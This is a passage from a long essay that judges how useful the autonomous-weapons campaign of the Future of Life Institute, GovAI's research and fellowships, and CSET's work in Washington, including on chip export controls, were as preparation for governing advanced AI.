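If autonomous weapons saved 50,000 soldiers, an extra one-in-80,000 chance of a nuclear war that killed four billion people would be enough to cancel the benefit. A critic who replied to the institute doubted that the chance would rise at all, because governments may feel less pressure to retaliate when the first losses are machines. Nobody has good evidence on this. If the institute is right, autonomous weapons are a serious risk factor, and that is enough to justify the campaign. Otherwise, the campaign's value to existential-risk work depends almost entirely on the practice it gives for larger problems.

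### From an open letter to the United Nations

The campaign began in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. CBS News' *Hawking, Musk* reported that the signatories, who included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, warned that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Musk had given the institute $10 million that January. More than 20,000 people eventually signed, according to Big Think's *Attack of the Slaughterbots*. Running such a letter should teach an organisation how to find wording that thousands of people will accept and how to get journalists' attention. It also gives the organisation a list of sympathetic AI researchers.

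*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short film that the Future of Life Institute made with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. In the film, a company shows off tiny drones that recognise a person's face and kill with an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of them against politicians and students. Russell and the institute showed the film in Geneva that November, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Common Dreams (2017) reported that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, hosted the screening. This work probably helped the institute get better at reaching the public and build closer ties with other campaigners.

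In 2018 the institute turned to companies. Its newsletter reported that over 220 companies and organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Google DeepMind was among them, so the institute was dealing with one of the companies building the most advanced AI.

The work at the United Nations is the closest match to what Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind. The Future of Life Institute (2018) reports that its staff member Ariel Conn spoke on a panel at the Geneva talks in August 2018 and read out a statement on the institute's behalf. She also helped to run a two-day meeting in Pretoria for UN delegates from the region, on autonomous weapons and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Someone who does this learns how delegations work and meets the officials who will write their countries' positions. About a week later, however,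 the Future of Life Institute (2018) publicly accused Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia of "obfuscating the process", which may have been accurate but can't have made those delegations easier to talk to.

The institute was still small when it released a sequel, *if human: kill()*, in 2021. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere counted a core team of nine, five of whom had other jobs or affiliations, to cover AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and existential risk in general. The institute had also just announced a $25 million grant programme with money from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. With so few people, its work on autonomous weapons could have taken significant time from other work, but the institute has not published how much time it spent.

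### Baum's criticism of the film

Seth Baum, who had proposed the realignment of AI researchers described earlier, shared the institute's aim. He had called the campaign "a test-case, a warm-up" for protecting humanity from dangerous technologies. But in a 2018 talk that Sempere quotes, he said that *Slaughterbots* had been "fairly poorly received by a lot of important people" in international security policy, and that this made it harder for its makers to get their message to them.

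Baum preferred a quieter method, which he described in *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* (Leung and Baum, 2018), a workshop with Jade Leung of the Future of Humanity Institute. He got to know people in Washington, learned their vocabulary and talked about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm. Security officials were very receptive to that message when it concerned autonomous weapons. He was raising the same subject as the Future of Life Institute, but in a way he thought would build relationships. Leung was more cautious and feared that officials would take any warning about powerful AI as a reason to acquire it.

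Baum named nobody in the passage Sempere quotes, but at least one prominent expert objected publicly. In December 2017 Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, argued in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that the film's scenario depended on implausible assumptions, such as the absence of any effective defence against small drones. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues from the institute replied in the same magazine a month later.

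The institute's later replies also dealt mostly with plausibility. When the Future of Life Institute (2021) released the sequel, it answered critics who had called the first film unrealistic by saying that "slaughterbots" had since been used on the battlefield. In its exchange with effective altruists, it said that the film was meant to be speculative and to raise awareness, and compared it to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. It estimated that such drones might cost $100 each, or $400 per death if half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost. The critic replied that a drone that cheap could fly only about 100 metres, and that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles.

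None of this answers Baum's objection, because a realistic film can still annoy the people its makers need to persuade. But Scharre's case suggests that the damage was limited, since he later appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast to discuss the benefits and risks of these weapons. Conn's work with UN delegates also continued after the film came out.

The film had about a million views on YouTube by the time of Sempere's evaluation, which shows that it reached people but not that it changed any government's position. It may also have affected different audiences differently, and Baum was right to worry most about the audience that was hardest to please, because the talks in Geneva require consensus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all but two countries are certain to accept a treaty and that each of those two has an independent 10% chance of agreeing, so the chance of a treaty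 is 1%. If a film is popular everywhere else but lowers the two countries' chances to 5% each, the chance of a treaty falls to 0.25%. There is no evidence that the film had this effect on any government, and the countries developing the weapons had strategic reasons to resist a ban anyway.

### Twelve years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In its 2020 statement, the institute expected "incremental progress at best" from these talks because any one country could block a new law. It recommended that governments also work through other international bodies and national laws.

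Its prediction has held up. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", meaning it might or might not be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes what followed. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries accepted a text defining the weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

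Supporters of a treaty hoped that a review conference in November would open formal negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, says the attempt failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Countries agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

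The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has been much more favourable. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. More recently, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported similar support. The resolutions are not binding. The institute can claim only a small share of the credit, because many governments, the Red Cross and a large coalition of campaigners wanted the same thing.

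As practice for governments, the campaign has produced an agreed definition but no binding rule. By the institute's reasoning, this is a bad sign for regulating AGI. But the failure would be more alarming if weapons had been the easy case. In the earlier exchange, the critic warned that as the weapons became more useful in battle, armies would become less willing to give them up, and Deen now reports that their use is growing in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa.

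Geneva may also have been the wrong place to practise. Leung argued in 2018 that UN bodies are slow and represent states, while large companies and security agencies matter most for AI. She expected small groups of powerful actors to reach agreements faster. An agreement between the few countries able to train the most advanced AI would not need the consent of 128 governments. The people negotiating it would therefore have limited use for experience in a forum where any government can block a decision.

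### What carried over to advanced AI

Some people and methods appear in both campaigns. Tegmark promoted the 2021 film, gave a talk in 2024 on why companies should build AI tools and not AGI, and still speaks for the Future of Life Institute. In a 2023 letter, the institute asked AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and Russell signed both this letter and the earlier one on weapons. In March 2025, the institute released one video on stopping slaughterbots and another on the dangers of building AGI.

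It is much less clear that the weapons campaign taught the institute to do these things. In January 2015, six months before the weapons letter, the institute had published an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. Hawking, Musk and DeepMind's founders signed it, so the institute had contacts at DeepMind before the 2018 pledge. If anything, the institute took the method of the open letter from its work on advanced AI and applied it to weapons. Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, would presumably have spoken for it whatever it campaigned on.

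Film-making is a better candidate, since *Slaughterbots* came years before the videos about AGI. There is also some evidence that the institute learned from its critics. The first film ended with a general warning from Russell, while the sequel supported a specific policy from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which security officials can take seriously even if they dislike the film. But this improvement in method happened within the weapons campaign, and the 2023 letter was again a dramatic public appeal. The letter got enormous attention, but no leading company paused.

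The institute lobbied for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its staff may have been better at this because colleagues had spent years with diplomats on autonomous weapons, but that is conjecture. The Act excludes military systems, and the people who wrote it were mostly members of the European Parliament and officials in Brussels and national ministries, not disarmament ambassadors. The EU also passes such laws by majority vote, so lobbyists there have to build a coalition, whereas in Geneva they mainly have to win over the last few objectors.

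The same caution applies to the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, or AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Like the weapons letter, the statement asks for a ban on a whole class of technology. The critic had objected years earlier that a weapons ban was poor preparation for AGI, because the aim with AGI was to develop it safely, not to ban it. That objection has less force now that the institute wants a ban on superintelligence. Still, an organisation that feared superintelligence could have made the same demand without ever working on drones.

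The contacts from Geneva and Pretoria would be the strongest evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument if one of those officials had later helped the institute with advanced AI. The institute's accounts of this work include no such case. The main lesson about procedure, that a consensus forum rarely produces strong law, could also have been learned with less effort. Baum made the same point about the UN in his 2018 workshop without having run a campaign there.

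Autonomous weapons and advanced AI have since become harder to separate. The Future of Life Institute (2017) addressed the arms race in weapons and the race between AI companies in separate principles. In February 2026 Tegmark commented on both at once, after the Pentagon gave an ultimatum to Anthropic, a leading AI company that had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He asked lawmakers to write such limits into law so that they would not depend on a company's policy. The institute's years of work on weapons were directly relevant to that dispute, whether or not they had also been good practice.

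## The Centre for the Governance of AI and research as training

Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that research could be worth doing mainly for its effect on the people who do it. His argument resembles the Future of Life Institute's hope of learning from a campaign. Dafoe started the group at Yale in 2016. According to GovAI's own history, it became an Oxford research centre in 2018 and left the university in 2021. Its staff study how governments and companies should manage AI and train other people to do the same.

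### What research is for

Dafoe's argument, set out in his 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, starts from uncertainty about where the danger lies. Many people who fear advanced AI imagine a single system far more intelligent than humans. Dafoe takes that possibility seriously but adds two others. Many AI systems might interact like the species in an ecosystem, or AI might be a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that could shift military power or make repression easier without any system escaping control. If the danger is a single system, researchers should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, but the other two possibilities call for experts on many more subjects.

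He then divides the effect of research into two stages. Research produces assets, which people later use when they make important decisions about AI. An asset can be a technical solution or an adviser whom a minister trusts.

In what Dafoe calls the product model, a study is valuable because it answers a specific question. Research on COVID-19 vaccines fits this model well because its purpose was to produce a vaccine. The field-building model also counts the expertise that researchers gain, their authority and contacts, and the junior people whom a project trains, tests and helps into jobs. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from these other assets. He puts the share at more than half for technical research on AI safety. He doesn't show a calculation for either number.

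The field-building model can justify a study whose findings nobody ever uses. One can write the value of a study as

$$V = uF + nqD,$$

where $u$ is the chance that somebody uses the findings and $F$ is what they would then be worth. The study has $n$ researchers, and it raises each one's chance of improving a later decision by $q$. The improvement is worth $D$. To use invented numbers, suppose that findings worth 100 have a 5% chance of being used, and that the work gives two researchers an extra 5% chance each of improving a decision by 200. The study is worth 5 + 20 = 25, and 80% of that comes from the researchers. If everyone ignores the findings, it is still worth 20.

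Dafoe's main example is nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, technical details and the personalities of a few officials, none of which Wells could have foreseen. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for the international control of AI to fail if it is written many years ahead. The people who tried to write it would still be better prepared for the real negotiation, if they had access to those in power.

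He adds that most researchers should probably still aim for good findings, just as governments award grants for basic research on merit even though they fund it partly to train scientists. He also says, though, that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and requires a written solution.

### Three studies from 2021

GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* cites the essay to explain why the centre was acquiring such varied expertise. The centre worked mostly on AI that year, but its output also included a paper on whether women's suffrage makes democracies more peaceful and another on tracing engineered pathogens to their makers. Three studies that GovAI published in 2021 are closer to its main subject, and their value differs greatly under the two models.

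For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In autumn 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to get more priority, and 59% supported checking potentially harmful work before publication. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Almost a third (31%) said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

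Under the product model, these results could help a conference decide whether to review risky papers, or show a company that it might lose staff over a weapons contract. But people who care about governance were probably more likely to answer, and opinions from 2019 are now a poor guide to what AI researchers think.

The survey looks better as training, because it was plausibly practice for a second survey on questions much closer to actual decisions. Markus Anderljung and Noemi Dreksler, who co-authored the first, helped run the second in 2023. It covered 50 possible safety practices for companies building the most advanced AI. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), the results circulated widely among policymakers in Britain and the EU. Anderljung later became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

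The second study is about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws nine lessons from the plan's failure. The most interesting is that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy in a crisis. Others, such as the lesson that agreement is difficult, are less surprising. The paper also notes that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies build it and other countries' progress is harder to verify. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful.

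Apart from any value as training, this study has limited value. It would help only if governments negotiated over AI, someone involved read it, and its lessons applied. The 2021 reviewer who criticised near-term AI work also doubted how much anyone could learn from talks in which perhaps neither side was negotiating seriously.

The study may have been worth much more as training. Dafoe writes that he learned a great deal about international control from research and conversations that he could not easily put on paper. By October 2021 he was leading DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance, where such knowledge could be useful. The study has also helped to train other people. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reuses extracts as course reading. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract in *Lessons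 from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), two years after the study was published.

The third study, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, seems the furthest from AI. According to GovAI's annual report for 2021, Ben Garfinkel surveyed new cryptographic methods and assessed predictions about their political effects. He had begun this work by 2019, when Dafoe listed it under the mapping of the "technical landscape" in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). Garfinkel and colleagues then wrote about ways to let people use sensitive information for one purpose without being able to misuse it for another. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper on applying such technologies to AI governance. They might one day let an inspector check a claim about an AI model without seeing the model, which would help with verification, one of the difficulties that Zaidi and Dafoe identify.

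The cryptography report may therefore have the most valuable findings of the three, though its value as training is less clear. Garfinkel became GovAI's acting director in 2021 and still runs it, but he had been part of the group since it was at Yale, and he doesn't need cryptography to manage it.

### Where the fellows went

GovAI's three-month fellowships apply the field-building model most directly. Each fellow does a supervised research project, attends seminars and meets people in the field. The programme had 12 fellows in 2022 and has grown quickly since.

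| Year | Fellows | Applications | Applications per fellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 28 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 269 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 222 |

The 2025 figure comes from the main text of GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), although the director's note gives 74. GovAI planned for about 100 fellows in 2026. It also hosts researchers for a year at a time (15 in 2025) and sends some to work temporarily in the British government and at the OECD.

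Former fellows have taken jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, at Britain's AI Security Institute and at think tanks such as RAND. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) also lists the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and the British technology ministry as employers. About 60% of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety.

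Jade Leung, a former researcher, took part in the 2018 workshop with Baum while at the Future of Humanity Institute and was later a GovAI affiliate. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. This is what Dafoe hoped for, but she is only one person, and nobody can say how much of her career she owes to GovAI.

An outsider's count of where fellows go is less impressive than the centre's own lists. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined over 600 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended any of nine fellowships, including GovAI's. Most of those now working in AI safety were at nonprofits, and more than a tenth of all the fellows had gone on to do another fellowship. Clay worked quickly, relied partly on AI tools and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, so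 he treats the results as a rough guide. Nonprofits can influence decisions through advice, but a programme that mostly trains people to work at other nonprofits influences them less directly.

### How many would have got there anyway

GovAI chooses its fellows from a very large pool, so many of them would probably have done well without it. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a list from another AI policy institute, includes a man who had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office before his GovAI fellowship, so he had entered government without its help. Two programmes can also claim credit for the same career. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a woman whose ERA fellowship was "a turning point" and who then spent time at GovAI before joining Microsoft.

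Even without GovAI, growing interest in AI would have brought more people into the field. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), applications to its similar fellowship rose from 638 to 6,089 in a year.

The best evidence of how much difference the fellowship makes is GovAI's 2024 survey of its alumni. The average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by one year and would increase their impact by 50%. People who enjoyed a programme may exaggerate its benefits, but the first estimate is modest. It suggests that the typical fellow expected they would have reached the same position a year later without the fellowship. That year can still be valuable because AI is changing so quickly.

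Suppose that 60% of 81 fellows, about 49 people, get jobs in AI governance. If 40% of the 81 would have done so anyway, the programme adds 16 people to the field. If only 20% would have, it adds 32. These numbers may be too high, because an institute with a fixed number of posts would have hired someone else. In that case the gain is only how much better the fellow is than the next-best candidate.

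GovAI could get much better evidence of its fellowship's effect by tracking the careers of applicants it almost accepted. If the 30 lowest-ranked people admitted and the 30 highest-ranked people rejected were about equally promising, a later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the fellowship. GovAI has built a database of what its alumni did next, but it has not published a comparison with rejected applicants.

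### Leaving Oxford

GovAI left Oxford because Dafoe was offered a job at DeepMind. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that the university would not let him hold both jobs, and that the centre's status at Oxford depended on his post there. The staff had already been considering a nonprofit because it would involve much less administration, and most of the centre's network worked elsewhere anyway.

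The 2021 reviewer thought the move might lose GovAI some prestige. A commenter on the announcement asked how an organisation partly led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest. When GovAI relaunched in October 2021, Garfinkel was in charge and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. Dafoe left the board in 2024.

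GovAI could hire and raise money freely while the philosophy faculty's freeze was shrinking the Future of Humanity Institute. The fellowships would have been very hard to expand under that freeze. GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, and its annual spending grew from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025. It was not fully independent at first, because another charity handled its legal and financial affairs until 2024.

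GovAI's access to officials improved after it left the University of Oxford. In 2023 its staff wrote memos for the British government, worked inside the technology ministry and spoke at the first global AI Safety Summit. In 2024 GovAI and the AI Security Institute co-hosted a conference on companies' safety commitments. After moving to London in April 2025, GovAI hosted an event where the British minister for AI spoke.

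Independence doesn't fully explain this, because governments everywhere began looking for AI experts after ChatGPT came out. GovAI's staff also kept their Oxford contacts and worked in the city until 2025. But losing the university's name didn't stop officials from consulting them.

### When training can excuse any topic

A defender could use the field-building model to justify research on almost any subject, since every project teaches somebody something. Dafoe recognised this problem and warned against funding every question in social science and computer science. Some readers still found the boundaries of his field unclear. One asked why it included both a secret project to build superintelligence and the effects of AI on inequality. The reply was that the field was too young to know which problems mattered most.

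The paper on women's suffrage is the best test of how far training can justify indirect research. Two of its authors, Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager, joined GovAI's core team. Barnhart later helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that witnesses cited in testimony to both houses of Congress, and Trager led a paper on the international governance of civilian AI. So a study with no connection to AI came before useful work on it. But the suffrage paper may have done little to bring them to AI, since both were already visiting GovAI in 2020 and political scientists need to publish in their home discipline.

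An organisation that justifies a remote topic as training should therefore compare it with a closer topic that would also train researchers. The study in the earlier example was worth 25. Suppose the same two researchers could have chosen a subject nearer the main dangers. It would train them slightly less well, raising each one's chance by 4%, but its findings would have a 20% chance of being used. That study would be worth 20 + 16 = 36. The remote topic is the better choice only if it teaches something that the closer one can't, or brings in someone who would not otherwise come. The organisation should name that skill or person before the project starts and check a few years later whether the benefit appeared.

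Dafoe's own point about urgency also limits the case for general preparation. As with the Cambridge centre's biodiversity work, that case was stronger a few years ago. Companies now have laws to comply with and need to know how to test and audit their models. GovAI's research has moved towards these needs, and its 2025 work includes methods for judging whether AI makes bioterrorism more likely and for checking whether companies follow their own safety policies. It still publishes less direct work, such as a comparison of the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, but even that answers a question officials were asking.

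Research may not be the best training for many of these jobs. GovAI also runs a twelve-week policy course, and for summer 2026 it planned a fellowship track for people in communications, operations and fundraising, who would work on projects other than traditional research. Someone who needs to learn how a ministry works would probably learn more from six months working in one than from writing a paper on a distant subject.

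## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and credibility in Washington

GovAI trains people who may later work in government. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy tried a quicker method. It gave Georgetown University in Washington $55 million over five years, its largest grant up to then, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank run largely by people who had already worked in government. Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but CSET has written mostly about semiconductors, skilled immigration, China and military technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that useful work on familiar problems makes officials more willing to listen about unfamiliar ones, and few organisations have had as much money or as many contacts as CSET to try this.

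### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the foundation expected governments to face growing demands for action on AI. Nobody could foresee which details of a law or a funding decision would matter, so the foundation wanted officials to have well-informed advisers when they had to act.

Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that technological superiority is not the same as security, because it prevents neither accidents nor what he called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part. His example of an emergent effect was the First World War. Open Philanthropy feared that AI could lead to an arms race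 or to a crisis in which each side thinks it must strike first, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make both more likely. It hoped CSET would get officials who wanted to win to worry about accidents as well.

The foundation worried that useful advice might not yet be possible, because the dangers were speculative and poorly understood. It also worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, might provoke regulation that "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". Its third concern was that the case for the grant depended heavily on CSET's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. If he left, the foundation would have to reconsider its support.

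Matheny left for the White House in early 2021. Open Philanthropy had just given CSET another $8 million, and that August it added $38.9 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, put CSET's total funding at over $100 million. Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, told the paper that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was a validation. The new grant shows that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but it was judging its own idea, and some of its evidence was private, including confidential conversations in which people in defence and intelligence vouched for Matheny.

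### How CSET got a hearing

Much of CSET's credibility came from its staff. Five of the eight founding team members that Open Philanthropy named had worked for the American government. One had analysed Chinese science for the CIA, and another had worked on arms control at the Pentagon. Matheny already sat on the commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security.

Helen Toner, who came to CSET from Open Philanthropy, had never worked for the American government. Yet within about six months of the grant, she testified before a commission that advises Congress on the risks of dealing with China. She said in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) that the commission asked about subjects CSET was already studying, so she took many of her answers from colleagues' draft reports. Most of that research was still unpublished, so officials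 seem to have trusted CSET's people and the Georgetown name first, and its research can only have earned their trust later.

The research did have strengths that well-connected former officials could not have supplied by themselves. CSET employs data scientists and translators, who studied almost 3,000 AI contracts from the Chinese military. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said the largest contracts went to state-owned companies, but most went to private firms and universities without traditional links to defence. Officials can use that finding whatever they think about advanced AI. CSET's staff also brief officials in person and work with them on legislation. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner adds that officials like public reports because they can send each other a link, while internal reports are often classified.

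CSET presents itself as nonpartisan and avoids campaigning. Toner told 80,000 Hours that people stop listening to a think tank if they expect every paper to conclude that the risks are high and need severe measures. A little probability shows why they are right to. Suppose an official thinks that a new technology has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous, and then an adviser warns about it. If the adviser gives warnings about a share $a$ of dangerous technologies and a share $b$ of harmless ones, the official should now believe that

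$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9b}.$$

A warning from an adviser who warns about 95% of dangerous technologies and 90% of harmless ones raises the official's estimate that a technology is dangerous only from 10% to 10.5%. If the adviser warns about 20% of the harmless ones instead, the estimate rises to about 35%.

Work on mainstream subjects helps because officials can see CSET reach many different conclusions. But an organisation could get the same benefit from direct research by publishing its reassuring results as well as its alarming ones. Toner partly did this in her first testimony. The commission was looking for threats from China, and she told it that AI was too general and too openly shared for the United States to keep within its borders.

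### Export controls on chip-making equipment

CSET's best claim to policy influence is its work on the equipment used to make computer chips. In 2019 its researchers studied what AI progress depends on, including skilled people, data and chips. They concluded that the United States and its allies should restrict China's access to certain chipmaking machines.

Toner explains that refusing to sell a country light bulbs would achieve nothing, because it could buy them anywhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and American firms supply most of the software for designing chips. Without these machines and this software, China would find it much harder to build its own industry and would stay dependent on American chips. Since the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips, this research was also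 more relevant to the main dangers than its subject suggests.

According to Sempere, CSET testified to the Senate Banking Committee that controls on chip-making hardware might make a difference, and recommended them in testimony to the Foreign Relations Committee. Saif Khan, who wrote much of CSET's research on chips, later joined the National Security Council, and Matheny was already at the White House. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

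The rule followed the research, resembled its recommendation and came from a government that had hired two of CSET's people. That is much better evidence of influence than the Cambridge centre had for its biodiversity work. However, American officials had been pressing the Dutch government to withhold the lithography machines since 2018, before CSET existed. Washington had also acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Some controls were probably coming anyway, and CSET may have helped officials choose better targets or act sooner. Showing more than that would require an account from the officials who drafted the rule.

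Other organisations also claim influence over the controls. Matheny later became head of RAND, a much larger think tank, and told an internal meeting there in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The government's priorities also differed from CSET's. Toner thinks the case for controlling equipment is straightforward, while the case for controlling chips is more complicated. But the public debate has mostly been about chips, and she says the government has not enforced the equipment controls particularly well.

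Supporters of the chip controls never agreed on the controls' purpose. Officials first justified them by citing China's military and its human rights abuses. But drones use small chips, and face recognition doesn't need a giant data centre, so the controls made more sense as a limit on China's most advanced AI. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, then defined winning as a larger market share for American chips, which is a reason to sell China more of them. Stix and Maas had recommended agreements between people who support the same policy for different reasons. This agreement became fragile as soon as officials had to decide whether the controls were working.

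Some of CSET's smaller claims are easier to believe. A government agency choosing between terms such as "generative AI" and "foundation models" for an influential document told CSET that one of CSET's explainers had directly affected its choice. The agency itself credited the explainer, although the only public account of this is Toner's. The example shows that officials used CSET's work when they had a practical question, though the choice of a term does not itself reduce existential risk.

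### What the mainstream work cost

Even if CSET did bring about the export controls, those controls may not have made catastrophe less likely. An American lead gives companies time to be careful, but they may not use it that way. The controls could also make China more hostile and more determined to catch up. Toner thinks the equipment controls did little harm of this kind, because China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to cut it off. She is less sure about the chip controls, though she notes that China's first response was mild.

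CSET's work may also have strengthened the idea that AI is a race with China. Sempere thought its research on chips and immigration was positive, but objected that it accepted "an adversarial framework". The criticism is awkward because Open Philanthropy had wanted to make officials less preoccupied with superiority.

Toner was aware of the danger from the start. In 2019 she called talk of an AI arms race premature, and she and the China specialist Elsa Kania discussed the problems with it in the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*. But in 2025 CSET's website promoted an interview with her titled *Will the U.S. LOSE the AI Race to China?* She explained in the interview what "winning" would mean, but a busy official who read only the title would miss that.

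Toner's defence is that American security policy was already organised around competition with China, and AI was a small part of it. When AI researchers explained why AI in particular was not a race, security officials treated their arguments as irrelevant. A think tank that refused to discuss competition would probably have had no audience. That justifies discussing it, but CSET could still have made the race more prominent. Toner herself told ChinaTalk that American AI companies now invoke competition with China to get faster permits for data centres and to avoid regulation.

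Hiring caused a slower change. CSET had about 30 people in 2019 and now has about 50. Sempere noticed that it could grow quickly because it did not look specifically for effective altruists. This also meant that new staff might not share the founders' concern, and by late 2025 most did not. Toner said that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI could arrive soon and change everything.

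Such a team can still do what the funder wanted, because people can study AI accidents without believing in AGI. One CSET report examines AI systems that help commanders make decisions, including how they fail in situations unlike their training and how armies should prepare their operators. Other work is closer to the attitude Danzig criticised. CSET's *Outpaced* recommends changing how military software gets security approval, so that leading American technology reaches troops faster but still securely. Former officials hired to be useful to the Pentagon will naturally write reports like this, and will also help choose the next recruits and topics.

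A staff with mixed opinions is less likely to warn about everything, so officials have more reason to take its warnings seriously. But it may not look for the dangers of advanced AI if it has little interest in the subject.

### Funder-backed fellows in Congress

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules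 that would restrain technology companies now.

Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET, and Matheny had sat on Horizon's advisory board. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, an objection that applies even if every fellow is honest.

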